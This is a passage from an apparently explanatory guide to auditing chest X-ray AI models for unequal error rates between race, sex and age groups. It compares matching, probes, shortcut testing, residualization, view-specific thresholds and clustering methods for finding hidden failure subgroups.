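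Matching the prevalence of disease should not by itself change the underdiagnosis rate, because that rate is calculated only among ill patients. The ill patients must have become more alike in other ways. They may have become closer in age, since Black patients in MIMIC-CXR were on average five years younger than white patients, or in their mix of diseases. By the counts that Glocker and colleagues published, 38% of white patients' test images without the "no finding" label showed pleural effusion, compared with 26% of Black patients'. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that underdiagnosed patients were less likely than ill patients generally to have effusion and more likely to have lung lesions. Ill Black patients may therefore have been more likely than ill white patients to have diseases that the models tended to miss.

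After matching, the sensitivity gap for effusion barely changed. The share of effusions the models detected was still 6 points lower in Black patients than in white patients in CheXpert, and 5 points lower in MIMIC-CXR. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarises the evidence as showing that racial disparities in underdiagnosis tend to disappear after controlling for age, sex and disease distribution. That summary fits the "no finding" results reasonably well, but not the effusion results.

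Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's images, and the gaps stayed much the same. In MIMIC-CXR, for example, the underdiagnosis rate for Black patients was 25% whether the model had been trained on MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert. The researchers took this as a sign that the gaps might come from the composition of the test sets and not from bias in the models. Alternatively, both models may have learned the same shortcut, as models from different hospitals can do with chest drains.

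Matching by resampling repeats images from small groups without adding new patients, so it cannot make the results more precise. Yet the interval for Asian patients' "no finding" results in MIMIC-CXR shrank from 71–77% to 73–74% after matching, which suggests that the matched intervals are too narrow. Matching on age can also hide a shortcut that works through age. If a model wrongly treats youth as evidence of health and one race group is younger, matching will close the race gap, but the model will still miss illness in young patients.

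A gap that disappears after matching still affects the patients the hospital treats. In the original MIMIC-CXR test set, the model missed disease in 25% of the Black patients' images that showed it, compared with 19% of the white patients'. An auditor should therefore report the unmatched gap as a measure of harm and use the matched gap to look for the cause.

### Ranking and threshold

In the matched MIMIC-CXR test set, sensitivity for effusion was 5 points lower for Black patients than for white patients, but the AUROC was slightly higher (0.90 against 0.89). Both can be true because the AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients within a group, not on the threshold.

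Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for healthy patients, a mean of 2 for ill patients, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. With a threshold of 1, sensitivity is 84% and the false positive rate is 16%. If the model scores everyone in one patient group 0.5 higher, it still ranks them in the same order, but more of them reach the threshold. If it instead scores only the ill patients in that group 0.5 lower, it ranks the group less accurately.

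| Group | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| All scores 0.5 higher | 0.92 | 93% | 31% |
| Only ill patients' scores 0.5 lower | 0.86 | 69% | 16% |

A threshold of 1.5 would restore the original error rates in the group whose scores are all higher, although using separate thresholds for patient groups raises its own problems. No threshold can restore those error rates in the group with the lower AUROC. Lowering its threshold to 0.5 would return sensitivity to 84% but raise the false positive rate to 31%.

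An auditor should therefore look at sensitivity, the false positive rate and the AUROC together. If sensitivity and the false positive rate are both higher in one group and the AUROC is similar, the scores have probably shifted. In their trial of meval, Sutariya and Petersen found signs of such a shift in MIMIC-CXR. Their test set had 1,757 images, one per patient, chosen to represent five race groups and 11 labels. For the "no finding" label, the false positive rate differed significantly between the race groups, but the AUROC did not.

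### Race and sex differences in 117 models

Lotfinia and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether this pattern held across their 117 chest X-ray models. Each model combined one of nine public image encoders with a simple classifier for one of 13 findings. Each model's threshold gave 80% sensitivity on separate validation images. The researchers compared four race groups in MIMIC-CXR and three in CheXpert, and measured the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest values.

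| Race difference within one hospital | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC difference | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUROC difference (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference per 100 images without the finding (expected by chance) | 12 (4) | 6 (3) |

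Race differences in sensitivity were also not significant within either hospital. However, in MIMIC-CXR, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, about twice the 29 expected if the two were unrelated. A shift in scores would produce this pattern. The pattern was weaker in CheXpert, with 48 models against 39 expected.

The differences could be large. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, Hispanic patients had a median false positive rate of 13% and a median sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for white patients. Comparing only false positive rates would make the models seem to serve young Hispanic patients better, although they missed half of the positive images in that group.

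The researchers then compared patients with the same type of X-ray view, in the same age band, or both. The view records whether the beam passed through the chest from front to back, as is common for patients too ill to stand, or from back to front. For each model, they averaged the race differences across these smaller sets of patients:

| Patients compared within the same | Models with a significant AUROC difference | Models with a significant difference in false positive rate |
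|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0 | 114 |
| Hospital and view | 0 | 102 |
| Hospital and age band | 0 | 103 |
| Hospital, view and age band | 0 | 88 |

View and age therefore cannot fully explain the differences in false positive rate. Some of the decline from 114 to 88 may be due to smaller groups rather than better matching.

The AUROC results are much less conclusive. In MIMIC-CXR, a difference typically had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. This threshold rose to 0.143 when the researchers held hospital, view and age constant. They also checked the test by shuffling the race labels and adding noise to the smallest group's scores. The test detected the resulting median AUROC difference of 0.078 only 64% of the time, even with patients from all hospitals combined. Within a single hospital, it could easily have missed moderate race differences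 in ranking.

Sex differences were similar to race differences. The false positive rate differed significantly between women and men in 93 models in MIMIC-CXR and 55 in CheXpert, but no AUROC difference was significant in either. In PadChest, a Spanish collection, however, the AUROC differed significantly in eight of 54 models. Seven of these detected an enlarged heart, and all seven did better in women. For age, however, the models also ranked patients less accurately in some groups. Within hospitals, the AUROC differed significantly between age bands in 64 of the 117 models, and the false positive rate did so in 116.

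The choice of encoder made little difference to the pattern. Lotfinia and colleagues built another 299 models from encoders they had trained in various ways and from one with random weights. Within hospitals, the median race difference in false positive rate was 9.2 points for the public encoders, 9.6 for encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each race category, and 9.3 for the random one. Balancing the encoder's training data therefore does not seem to be enough to remove the difference. The classifiers on top of the encoders always learned from the same kind of labelled images, so these labels and the patients they described could still have caused the differences.

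The team found a similar contrast when it rechecked published results from nine other studies covering six types of medical imaging. Only one of 34 AUROC differences between patient groups was significant, compared with 36 of 49 differences in sensitivity or false positive rate. These tests used published averages and group sizes, so they are less reliable than the team's own tests.

The main result comes from two American hospitals and from simple classifiers on fixed encoders, so it may not hold for models trained end to end. The threshold also matters, since a hospital might choose one that gives a sensitivity well above or below 80%. The researchers suggest checking the threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing it would safely remove the differences.

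### Why a score shift does not rule out a shortcut

A shift in scores can come from a shortcut, a true difference in prevalence or inaccurate labels. In the example with normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives

odds of disease at score x = p / (1 − p) × e^(2x − 2)

where p is the prevalence. Adding 0.5 to x multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. A model that recognised a patient's group and adjusted for prevalence would therefore produce the same shift if 23% of one group and 10% of the other had the disease in the training data.

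If the disease really is that much more common in one group, the adjustment makes the scores more accurate. If the hospital mostly X-rayed the sicker members of one group, the difference in prevalence comes from referral, and a model that uses group membership to predict disease has learned a shortcut. Or the true prevalence could be 23% in both groups, and doctors or labelling software missed more than half of the cases in one of them. If they missed cases at random, a model could still rank that group's patients correctly while giving them scores that are too low.

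The AUROC within each group could be the same in all three situations, so a model can use race or sex as a shortcut without any AUROC gap between the groups. Other shortcuts can also change the AUROC, as drains seem to have done in Olesen and colleagues' comparison of men and women.

Among patients with the same hospital, view and age band, differences in these features cannot explain much of the remaining gap. The patients may still differ in ward, scanner and whether they had a drain or ECG cables, and the model may still use their race or sex directly.

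## Test whether a shortcut causes the gap

A gap between patient groups that remains after matching may still come from a shortcut. For a feature to cause the gap, the model must be able to detect it, the model's predictions must depend on it, and that dependence must produce more errors in one group than in another. The tests below address different parts of this sequence. A model encodes an attribute, such as race, if its embedding contains information that someone could use to predict the attribute. Dependence is how much the predictions change when a researcher removes that information. Encoding is easier to measure than dependence, and many studies measured only encoding.

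### Look for the attribute in the embedding

The usual test for encoding is a probe. The auditor freezes the weights of the trained disease model, replaces its classification head with a new one, and trains the new head to predict the attribute from the embeddings. If the new head does better than chance on patients it wasn't trained on, the embeddings contain information about the attribute, even though nobody trained the encoder to find it.

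Sutariya and Petersen trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, then probed it by training a new head to predict race, which reached an AUROC of 0.64. Brown and colleagues probed their pleural effusion detectors for age. The predictions were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained from the start to predict age. The effusion detectors had therefore kept some information about age, but much less than the images contain.

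Training a network to predict the attribute directly shows how much a disease model could learn about it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including images from hospitals outside the training data, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists are not known to be able to identify race from these images.

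The researchers then checked whether some obvious difference between the patients could explain the result:

| Information available to the model | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.91 to 0.99 |

Models also recognized race about as well in images with no recorded disease, among patients of similar body mass index, and when trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine. These checks rule out those variables as the main explanation, but not variables that the researchers did not record. Models usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image, and did better than chance even when the image was reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. Covering one part of the X-ray will therefore not prevent a model from recognizing a patient's race.

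Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, trained models only on counts of how many pixels in each X-ray had each shade of grey. They used 298,827 images from three American medical centres and MIMIC-CXR. The best model, a set of decision trees, distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUROC of 0.77. The best neural network reached 0.69.

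Differences between hospitals probably explain part of the 0.77. The best trees reached only 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the three centres combined, but 0.77 when the two were pooled. By the published counts, 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 40% of the others came from Black patients, so a model that detected only whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would predict race with an AUROC of about 0.63. Grey levels did carry some information about race within a single centre, where the best result was 0.73.

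Burns and colleagues also trained networks on whole images from one model of scanner. The networks recognised race with an AUROC of 0.99, whether or not the researchers restricted the images to one X-ray tube voltage and a narrow range of exposures. A network therefore does not need differences in these settings to recognise race.

### Why encoding does not prove use

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first rises with the amount of fluid around the lungs, and the second differs between race groups. A head that detects effusion multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 0. A probe could predict race perfectly from the second number, although race has no effect on the diagnosis.

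In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), an early version of their study on matching race groups, Glocker, Jones and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but gives an unknown number of false alarms. A model cannot use information that its embedding does not contain, so a negative result suggests that the disease head does not use the information, but a positive result does not show whether it does. This reasoning holds only if the probe is at least as flexible as the head, since a simpler probe could miss information that the head could use.

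Even networks never trained on X-rays produce embeddings from which race can be predicted. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, probed six encoders, four of which had been trained only on ordinary photographs and other natural images. The AUROC for distinguishing Black from white patients ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. A useful control is therefore to run the same probe on a network that was never trained on the disease. Sutariya and Petersen report that earlier work found about as much racial information in disease models as in a network trained on everyday images, and they take this as a sign that racial shortcuts played at most a minor part. The comparison suggests that training on the disease had not made the encoder more sensitive to race, but the head could still have used the racial information the encoder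 already captured.

Brown and colleagues' effusion experiments are more direct evidence that how much a model encodes about a patient's group is a poor guide to how unfair the model is. Models that encoded similar amounts of information about age had very different disparities depending on their training data.

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared two chest X-ray encoders. One was a proprietary foundation model whose developers had trained it on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States, and the other was a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert. The researchers found the three main directions in which each model's embeddings varied and tested whether men and women, or pairs of race groups, differed along them, instead of using a probe. Ten of the 12 comparisons were significant for the foundation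 model and four for the DenseNet.

The group gaps were larger too. The researchers built three disease classifiers on the foundation model, matched the test groups for age and disease prevalence, and measured sensitivity minus the false positive rate. For "no finding", this measure was 6.8% to 7.8% below the average across groups in women. For pleural effusion, it was 10.7% to 11.6% below the average in Black patients.

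Stronger encoding and larger gaps occurred together here, but the study compared only two encoders, and many other differences between them could explain the gaps. The DenseNet had learned its features from the hospital that supplied the test images. The foundation model's features were fixed, and the classifiers built on it were less accurate overall. To show that encoding caused the gaps, the researchers would have had to change how strongly one model encoded sex or race and keep everything else the same.

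*An investigation into the causes of race bias* studies models that outline the heart on MRI scans, and also calls encoding a likely cause of unequal performance. A classifier could predict race from the model's embeddings. Race was easiest to recognise from fat under the skin and image artefacts, and harder from the heart itself. That makes a shortcut plausible, but the classifier could predict race just as well if the model did not use race to outline the heart.

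### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues designed their method, shortcut testing, to make this kind of controlled change. It trains many versions of a model that differ in how strongly they encode an attribute, and checks whether their unfairness changes with the encoding:

1. Add a second head that predicts the attribute, such as age, from the same embedding as the disease head.
2. Train the model repeatedly while varying how the second head influences the encoder. A positive setting rewards the encoder for keeping information about age, zero gives an ordinary disease model, and a negative setting rewards it for making age harder to predict.
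3. Probe each finished model to measure how much information about age its embedding contains.
4. Measure each model's unfairness and calculate the correlation between encoding and unfairness.

The researchers trained five models at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125 models per experiment. To measure unfairness by age without dividing patients into bands, they fitted one curve for how sensitivity changed with age and another for the false positive rate, then averaged the steepness of the two. On this scale, 0.02 means the odds of a positive result change by about 22% per decade of age, and 0 means no steady change.

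Whether a positive or negative correlation indicates a shortcut depends on how the researchers measured encoding. For age, they used the probe's average error, which is higher when the model encodes less information about age. A negative correlation between this error and unfairness indicates a shortcut, because it means models become fairer as they encode less about age. For race, they used the probe's AUROC, which is higher when the model encodes more information, so a positive correlation indicates a shortcut.

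| Task | Attribute | Correlation | p-value | Evidence of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | −0.22 | 0.016 | Yes, weak |
| Effusion, data with a larger age difference | Age | −0.67 | below 0.001 | Yes, strong |
| Effusion, age-balanced data | Age | 0.12 | 0.22 | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | −0.18 | 0.075 | No |

The effusion experiments are a good check of the method because the researchers built the second dataset to encourage an age shortcut and the third to discourage one, and the test gave the expected result in both. With the second dataset, models that encoded little age information had roughly half the disparity of the others and were only slightly less accurate overall.

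The correlation in the original data is harder to interpret because models with less age information were slightly fairer but also less accurate. A model that gives everyone the same score has no gap, so some of the improvement in fairness could have come from making the models worse. Brown and colleagues limited this problem by excluding models with an AUROC below 0.8, and their definition of a shortcut also requires that the attribute should not considerably improve performance.

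For an enlarged heart, they compared Black and white patients using CheXpert images. Unfairness, measured by equalized odds, rose with the amount of racial information in the embedding. Some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original, so lower accuracy cannot fully explain the result. This is among the clearest evidence that a chest X-ray model's use of race can contribute to unequal error rates, although it covers only one disease at one hospital.

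Changing how much age information the acne model encoded made no significant difference to its unfairness, so the test gave no evidence that an age shortcut caused the gap. A shortcut had seemed likely because patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. Its unfairness score was between 0.058 and 0.076, compared with an average of 0.038 for effusion models with similar age encoding that had learned from the deliberately biased data. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older people, or that its labels may be less accurate for them.

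Acne and effusion differ less than the yes and no in the table suggest. Their correlations of −0.18 and −0.22 are similar, and a correlation of −0.18 across all 125 models would have had a p-value just below 0.05. The acne experiment is good evidence that changing the age information did little to the gap, but it does not rule out a small shortcut. Because the p-value depends on how many models the researchers train, an auditor should also look at how much the gap changes between the models with the most and the least encoding.

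The test requires training settings that produce models that differ widely in how strongly they encode the patient group, and a fairness measure precise enough to show a change, which is hard to get when a group is small. The auditor also needs the training data and the ability to retrain the model many times, so a hospital usually cannot run the test on a product it has bought.

Lotfinia and colleagues instead trained some of their encoders on X-rays paired with edited radiology reports. In one version of the reports, they deleted words for race and sex and ages written in digits. In the other, they added a sentence stating the patient's race, sex and age band. The median race difference in false positive rate was 9.2 points with the deletions and 10.2 with the added sentence, so deleting demographic words did little to prevent the gap. This result would be evidence against a racial shortcut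 only if the edits substantially changed how well race could be predicted from the embeddings, which is why shortcut testing includes a probe of every model.

### Remove the attribute from the embedding

Residualization is cheaper because the encoder stays as it is. The auditor fits a linear regression that predicts each number in the embedding from the attribute, then subtracts the prediction:

new embedding = original embedding − part predicted from the attribute

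For an attribute with two values, this is close to subtracting each group's average embedding, so the groups no longer differ on average. The auditor then trains a new disease head on the altered embeddings. The fall in AUROC measures how much the original predictions depended on the attribute.

Kim and colleagues applied this to 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images of 60,518 patients. They removed 24 attributes one at a time (four demographic attributes and 20 diagnoses from hospital records) and measured the effect on ten X-ray findings in six encoders, for a total of 1,440 combinations.

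| Attribute removed | AUROC of the probe for it | Average AUROC lost for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The embeddings predicted sex much better than heart failure, but removing information about sex had almost no effect on performance. Removing information about age lowered performance by 0.012. The ranking of the 24 attributes was nearly the same in all six encoders, which suggests that it depends more on the patients and their diseases than on the design of the network.

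The odds ratio between an attribute and a finding was a much better guide to AUROC loss than the strength of encoding. Kim and colleagues took the logarithm of each odds ratio and ignored its sign, so that 2 and ½ counted as equally strong. This measure explained 51% of the variation in AUROC loss. Among attributes with two values, adding the strength of encoding explained only another 0.6 percentage points. This supports using odds ratios to decide which features to test first, but the hospital should calculate its own. When the researchers left out each finding in turn and predicted its AUROC losses from the other nine, the predictions were worse than a simple average for four of the ten findings.

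A large loss can occur even when the attribute is not a shortcut. Heart failure, for example, can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to collect in and around the lungs, so removing its trace also removes genuine signs of the findings the model is supposed to detect. Kim and colleagues therefore describe their measure as an association, not proof that the model relies on the attribute itself.

### Can residualization explain a group gap?

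Kim and colleagues also tested whether removing these attributes would narrow the gaps between patient groups. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together lowered the overall AUROC by 0.026 but barely changed the average AUROC gaps between the sexes and between age groups. Across nine encoders, the AUROC gap between the best and worst of four race groups averaged 0.069, far more than the 0.0015 drop in AUROC from removing race. In the six main encoders, removing race changed this gap only from 0.071 to 0.070, while removing the two heart conditions widened it to 0.079.

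The researchers conclude that encoding, dependence and group gaps are separate quantities. Their comparison of encoding with dependence supports this well, but the evidence on race gaps is weaker.

The first is chance. Lotfinia and colleagues found that chance alone produces a sizeable AUROC difference between the best and worst race groups in MIMIC-CXR. Much of the 0.069 gap could therefore be noise, especially since the average AUROC of each race group in Kim and colleagues' study was nearly the same, between 0.752 and 0.767. Their confidence interval for the gap excludes zero, but this is nearly always the case for a difference that cannot be negative.

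The second reason is that removing race subtracts the same vector from the embedding of everyone in a race group. If the disease head is linear and stays the same, this shifts every score in the group by the same amount, so the AUROC within the group doesn't change. Only retraining the head can change it. We would therefore expect the AUROC gap to stay nearly constant after removing race, whether or not the original model used race.

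Such a shortcut would instead show up in error rates at the threshold, where the gap can be considerable even if AUROC falls very little. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a threshold of 1 gave a sensitivity of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%. Suppose two patient groups are the same size, and 15.5% of the first and 10% of the second have the disease in the training data. A model that detects a patient's group and adjusts for this difference will score everyone in the first group 0.25 higher.

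| | Group with 15.5% prevalence | Group with 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 16% |

Removing the adjustment would make these rates equal but lower the overall AUROC by only about 0.0016, close to the average loss of 0.0015 that Kim and colleagues measured for race. A loss that small therefore can't rule out such a gap because of race in their models, though it doesn't show that there was one. The gaps they found between race groups and between age groups were larger at the threshold, at 14 to 17 percentage points in the false positive rate compared with 0.05 to 0.07 in AUROC. An auditor who uses residualization should therefore compare sensitivity and false positive rates before and after removing the attribute, with the threshold set in the same way each time.

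Linear removal also leaves other traces. After Kim and colleagues removed sex and race, a more flexible probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91. A linear disease head cannot use most of this remaining information, but a more complex head could, and so could an encoder that keeps learning during training on the disease. Kim and colleagues also tried non-linear removal on five attributes, and heart failure and age still mattered most and sex and race least.

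The main results come from one hospital, where many patients were seriously ill and 60.5% of the images came from portable machines. In a check on CheXpert data, removing race also had almost no effect on AUROC, and a race gap remained. CheXpert does not include heart failure or the other diagnoses, so the check could not test those results.

### View and other acquisition factors

A patient's race can be associated with how a hospital takes the X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues presumed that the hospitals behind MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert imaged patients the same way regardless of race. William Lotter challenged that assumption in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Nature Communications, 2024). Sutariya and Petersen cite the paper as evidence that technical factors such as the view contribute strongly to a model's ability to recognise race. According to Lotfinia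 and colleagues, Lotter also narrowed a difference in underdiagnosis between race groups by choosing a separate threshold for each view.

Suppose a model detects 90% of disease in front-to-back images, the usual view for patients too ill to stand, and 70% in back-to-front images. Within each view, it is equally sensitive for both patient groups. If 60% of group A's ill patients and 40% of group B's have front-to-back images, sensitivity is 82% in group A and 78% in group B. Using a separate threshold for each view, set to give 80% sensitivity in both, would close the gap without using patients' race.

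This change would make the model miss 20% of disease in front-to-back images instead of 10%, and those images often show the sickest patients. The hospital could instead lower only the back-to-front threshold until sensitivity reached 90% in both views, but this would produce more false alarms among patients with back-to-front images.

If view-specific thresholds close a gap, the gap came at least partly from differences between the views. The model may have used the view as a shortcut, but it is also possible that front-to-back images show more advanced disease, which is easier to see, or that image quality differs between the views. To separate these explanations, an auditor could compare the two views among patients with similarly severe disease, or retrain the model on data in which the view no longer predicts the disease.

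View is also unlikely to be the full explanation. If 60% of one race group's images and 40% of another's were front-to-back, a model that recognised only the view would predict race with an AUROC of just 0.60. Reaching 0.91 from view alone would require a difference of 82 percentage points between the groups. Most of Lotfinia and colleagues' models had race differences in false positive rate even among patients with the same view at the same hospital, so setting a separate threshold for each view would not have been enough to equalise the rates in those models.

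Treatment can provide further clues to race. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise race from 15,000 chest X-rays and selected the images it confidently classified as white or Asian. They then compared the two groups using their system, which uses language models to describe how sets of images differ. It reported implanted drug-delivery devices and certain breathing-tube positions more often in the images classified as white, and normal lungs more often in those classified as Asian. The researchers conclude that non-biological differences largely explain how models recognise race.

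That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The two sets of images may differ in features the network did not use to separate them, and the researchers did not test whether removing the devices changed its predictions. They also did not match the patients for illness, so the Asian patients in the sample may have been healthier. Their system's top suggestion was correct in only 47% of test cases with known answers. They describe the result as underdiagnosis of Asian patients, although the network predicted race and made no diagnoses. The devices and tubes are useful additions to an auditor's list of suspect features, but the auditor would still need to test whether a network uses them.

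### What to conclude from the tests

When the suspected feature is visible and labelled, a balanced test set offers another route, as in Olesen and colleagues' comparison of men and women with equal drain rates. It needs no access to the model's embeddings. The tests differ in what they require and what they can show:

| Test | What the auditor needs | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
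|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Embeddings and a record of the attribute | The embedding contains information about the attribute | The model uses that information |
| Shortcut testing | Training data and many retrained models | The gap changes with the strength of encoding | How much of the gap comes from the shortcut |
| Residualization | Embeddings and a new disease head | Accuracy depends on information linearly associated with the attribute | Whether the attribute or an associated sign of disease is responsible |
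| Balanced test set | Labels for the suspected feature | The gap changes with how common the feature is in each group | Whether the feature or something associated with it, such as severity, is responsible |
| Separate thresholds by view | Scores and the recorded view | Part of the gap comes from differences between views | Whether the model uses the view as a shortcut |

Results can appear to conflict because the tests measure different things. Brown and colleagues found that racial information contributed to unequal error rates in detecting an enlarged heart, while Kim and colleagues reported that removing racial information hardly affected AUROC across ten findings, including an enlarged heart. Brown and colleagues retrained the whole network and measured errors at a threshold, using CheXpert. Kim and colleagues kept the encoder fixed, removed only linear information about race and measured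 ranking, mostly in MIMIC-CXR. For an auditor concerned about missed disease at a fixed threshold, the kind of evidence Brown and colleagues provide is more relevant.

A test that changes the suspected feature and then measures the chosen gap should therefore carry the most weight. The common combinations of results suggest different conclusions:

| Results | Most reasonable conclusion | Next step |
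|---|---|---|
| The probe finds nothing, but there is a gap | The model is unlikely to use the attribute itself | Test devices and acquisition factors that are more common in one group |
| The probe succeeds, but the gap stays the same when encoding changes | The encoding is probably incidental | Check labels, severity and how the disease looks in each group |
| Removing the attribute costs little AUROC, but error rates become more equal | The attribute probably shifts the scores of one group | Check whether a real difference in prevalence justifies the shift |
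| Removing the attribute costs much AUROC, but the gap remains | The attribute is associated with useful information and probably does not cause most of the gap | Keep the information and look for another cause |
| The gap closes in a balanced test set, but not when encoding changes | A difference in severity, or another feature that the balancing also evened out, may be responsible | Match on severity and repeat the test |
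| No test finds an effect, but the intervals are wide | The cause is unknown | Report the gap and collect more patients from the smaller group |

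## Search for shortcuts that nobody has labelled

The tests so far start from a feature that someone has recorded or already suspects. A model can also fail on patients who share a feature that no file header or hospital record mentions. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures do not always follow the attributes that developers have.

A comparison by sex or race may show almost no difference in performance. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 88% in men and 87% in women. But when software grouped the images without using patient records, one cluster had a false positive rate of 17%, compared with 6% overall. Images in that cluster showed women and medical devices more often than the other images did.

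### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues introduced the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of cases that share a label but differ in ways that affect the model's performance or the patient's care. For example, the label "pneumothorax" covered patients with and without a chest drain, and the researchers' detector performed much worse on patients without one.

"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" describes three ways to look for unlabelled subsets of cases on which a model performs worse. An expert can list the subtypes of a disease in advance and label them in the test set, but will miss any subtype that nobody thought of. An expert can also look for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which is how a radiologist noticed that a model missed more collapsed lungs when the X-ray showed no chest drain,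 although rare patterns are easy to overlook. Finally, an algorithm can cluster similar images so that the clusters' error rates can be compared.

Their trial of automatic clustering had mixed results. Among the pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 84% of images in the low-error cluster and 17% in the high-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed. The method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The model there recognised abnormal images much better when they contained metal implants or other hardware (AUROC 0.98, against 0.91 overall), but hardware was about equally common in the two clusters (26% and 29%).

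### How subgroup discovery works

Later methods, known as subgroup discovery or slice discovery, refine this idea. Olesen and colleagues used the following procedure to trace a gap between men and women to chest drains, and to find the possible ECG cable shortcut:

1. **Collect embeddings.** Run the model on images it was not trained on and save the embedding of each. Olesen and colleagues took embeddings from the model under test, because its classification head can use only the information they contain.
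2. **Reduce the dimensions.** Clustering works poorly on thousands of numbers per image. They inserted a small extra layer with 128 outputs and trained it on the diagnosis, so that it would keep the information relevant to the model's predictions.
3. **Cluster diseased and healthy cases separately.** Each cluster then contains only one kind of error, either missed disease or false alarms.
4. **Rank the clusters by error.** They used the Brier score and took its uncertainty into account. The "worst" cluster was the one whose error was highest at the lower end of its 95% interval, which makes it harder for a tiny cluster to come top because of a few bad predictions.
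5. **Inspect the worst and best clusters** side by side, and form a hypothesis about what distinguishes them.
6. **Label a sample** of images from those clusters, which is far less work than labelling a whole dataset.
7. **Test the hypothesis,** for instance by making the feature equally common in both patient groups and measuring the gap again.

The last step matters most for fairness, because a cluster with many errors does not show that any patient group fares worse.

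### Fifteen clusters in a heart model

Bissoto and colleagues used a simplified version of a method called Domino, which clusters images by both their appearance and the model's predictions. It chooses the clusters that make the data most probable, where the contribution of one image is

Σ P(k) × P(z | k) × P(ŷ | k)^γ, summed over all clusters k

Here z is the image's embedding and ŷ is the model's prediction. If γ is 0, the method groups images by appearance alone. A larger γ gives more weight to grouping images with similar predictions. The embeddings came from CLIP, a general encoder trained on non-medical images and captions. The original Domino also uses the disease labels, but Bissoto and colleagues left these out so that a hospital could apply the method to new, unlabelled images.

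The researchers had 223,228 X-rays from CheXpert Plus. They trained the heart model on 80% of them, fitted 15 clusters on another 10%, and assigned the remaining 22,281 images to those clusters. For comparison, they measured performance in 17 groups based on recorded information such as sex, age, race, view and other diseases.

| | Recorded groups | Discovered clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of an enlarged heart | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |
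| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |

The clusters clearly differ more than the recorded groups, but the accuracy figures make the problem look worse than it is. The model's overall sensitivity was 47% and its specificity was 94%. Even if every cluster had these same rates, accuracy would have ranged from 90% where prevalence was 8% to 65% where it was 61%. Differences in prevalence alone could therefore produce most of the spread.

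Sensitivity does not depend directly on prevalence, and it differed significantly in seven of the 15 clusters. However, the method used the model's predictions to form the clusters, so a cluster of high-scoring images will have high sensitivity and low specificity almost by construction. In the least accurate cluster, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 2%, so the model classified nearly every image as positive and its accuracy roughly equalled the prevalence of the disease. Even a perfectly calibrated model would do this in a cluster where every image scored about 0.6. The least accurate cluster was also the only one in which the AUROC differed significantly, and ranking patients is harder when their scores are similar.

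The clusters are more useful as a guide to what the auditor should examine next. Bissoto and colleagues compared each cluster with the recorded information and found the strongest associations with acquisition factors, especially the view and whether the image was taken from the front or the side. Medical devices were also important in several clusters. Sex was only mildly associated with five clusters, and the only significant association with ethnicity was for Pacific Islanders in one cluster.

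This pattern partly reflects the choice of encoder. Replacing CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a similar encoder trained on biomedical images and text, left the range of accuracy about the same but changed the clusters. Four were now associated with lung disease, whereas none had been before, and one contained mainly older patients. An auditor who uses only one encoder may therefore miss some failures.

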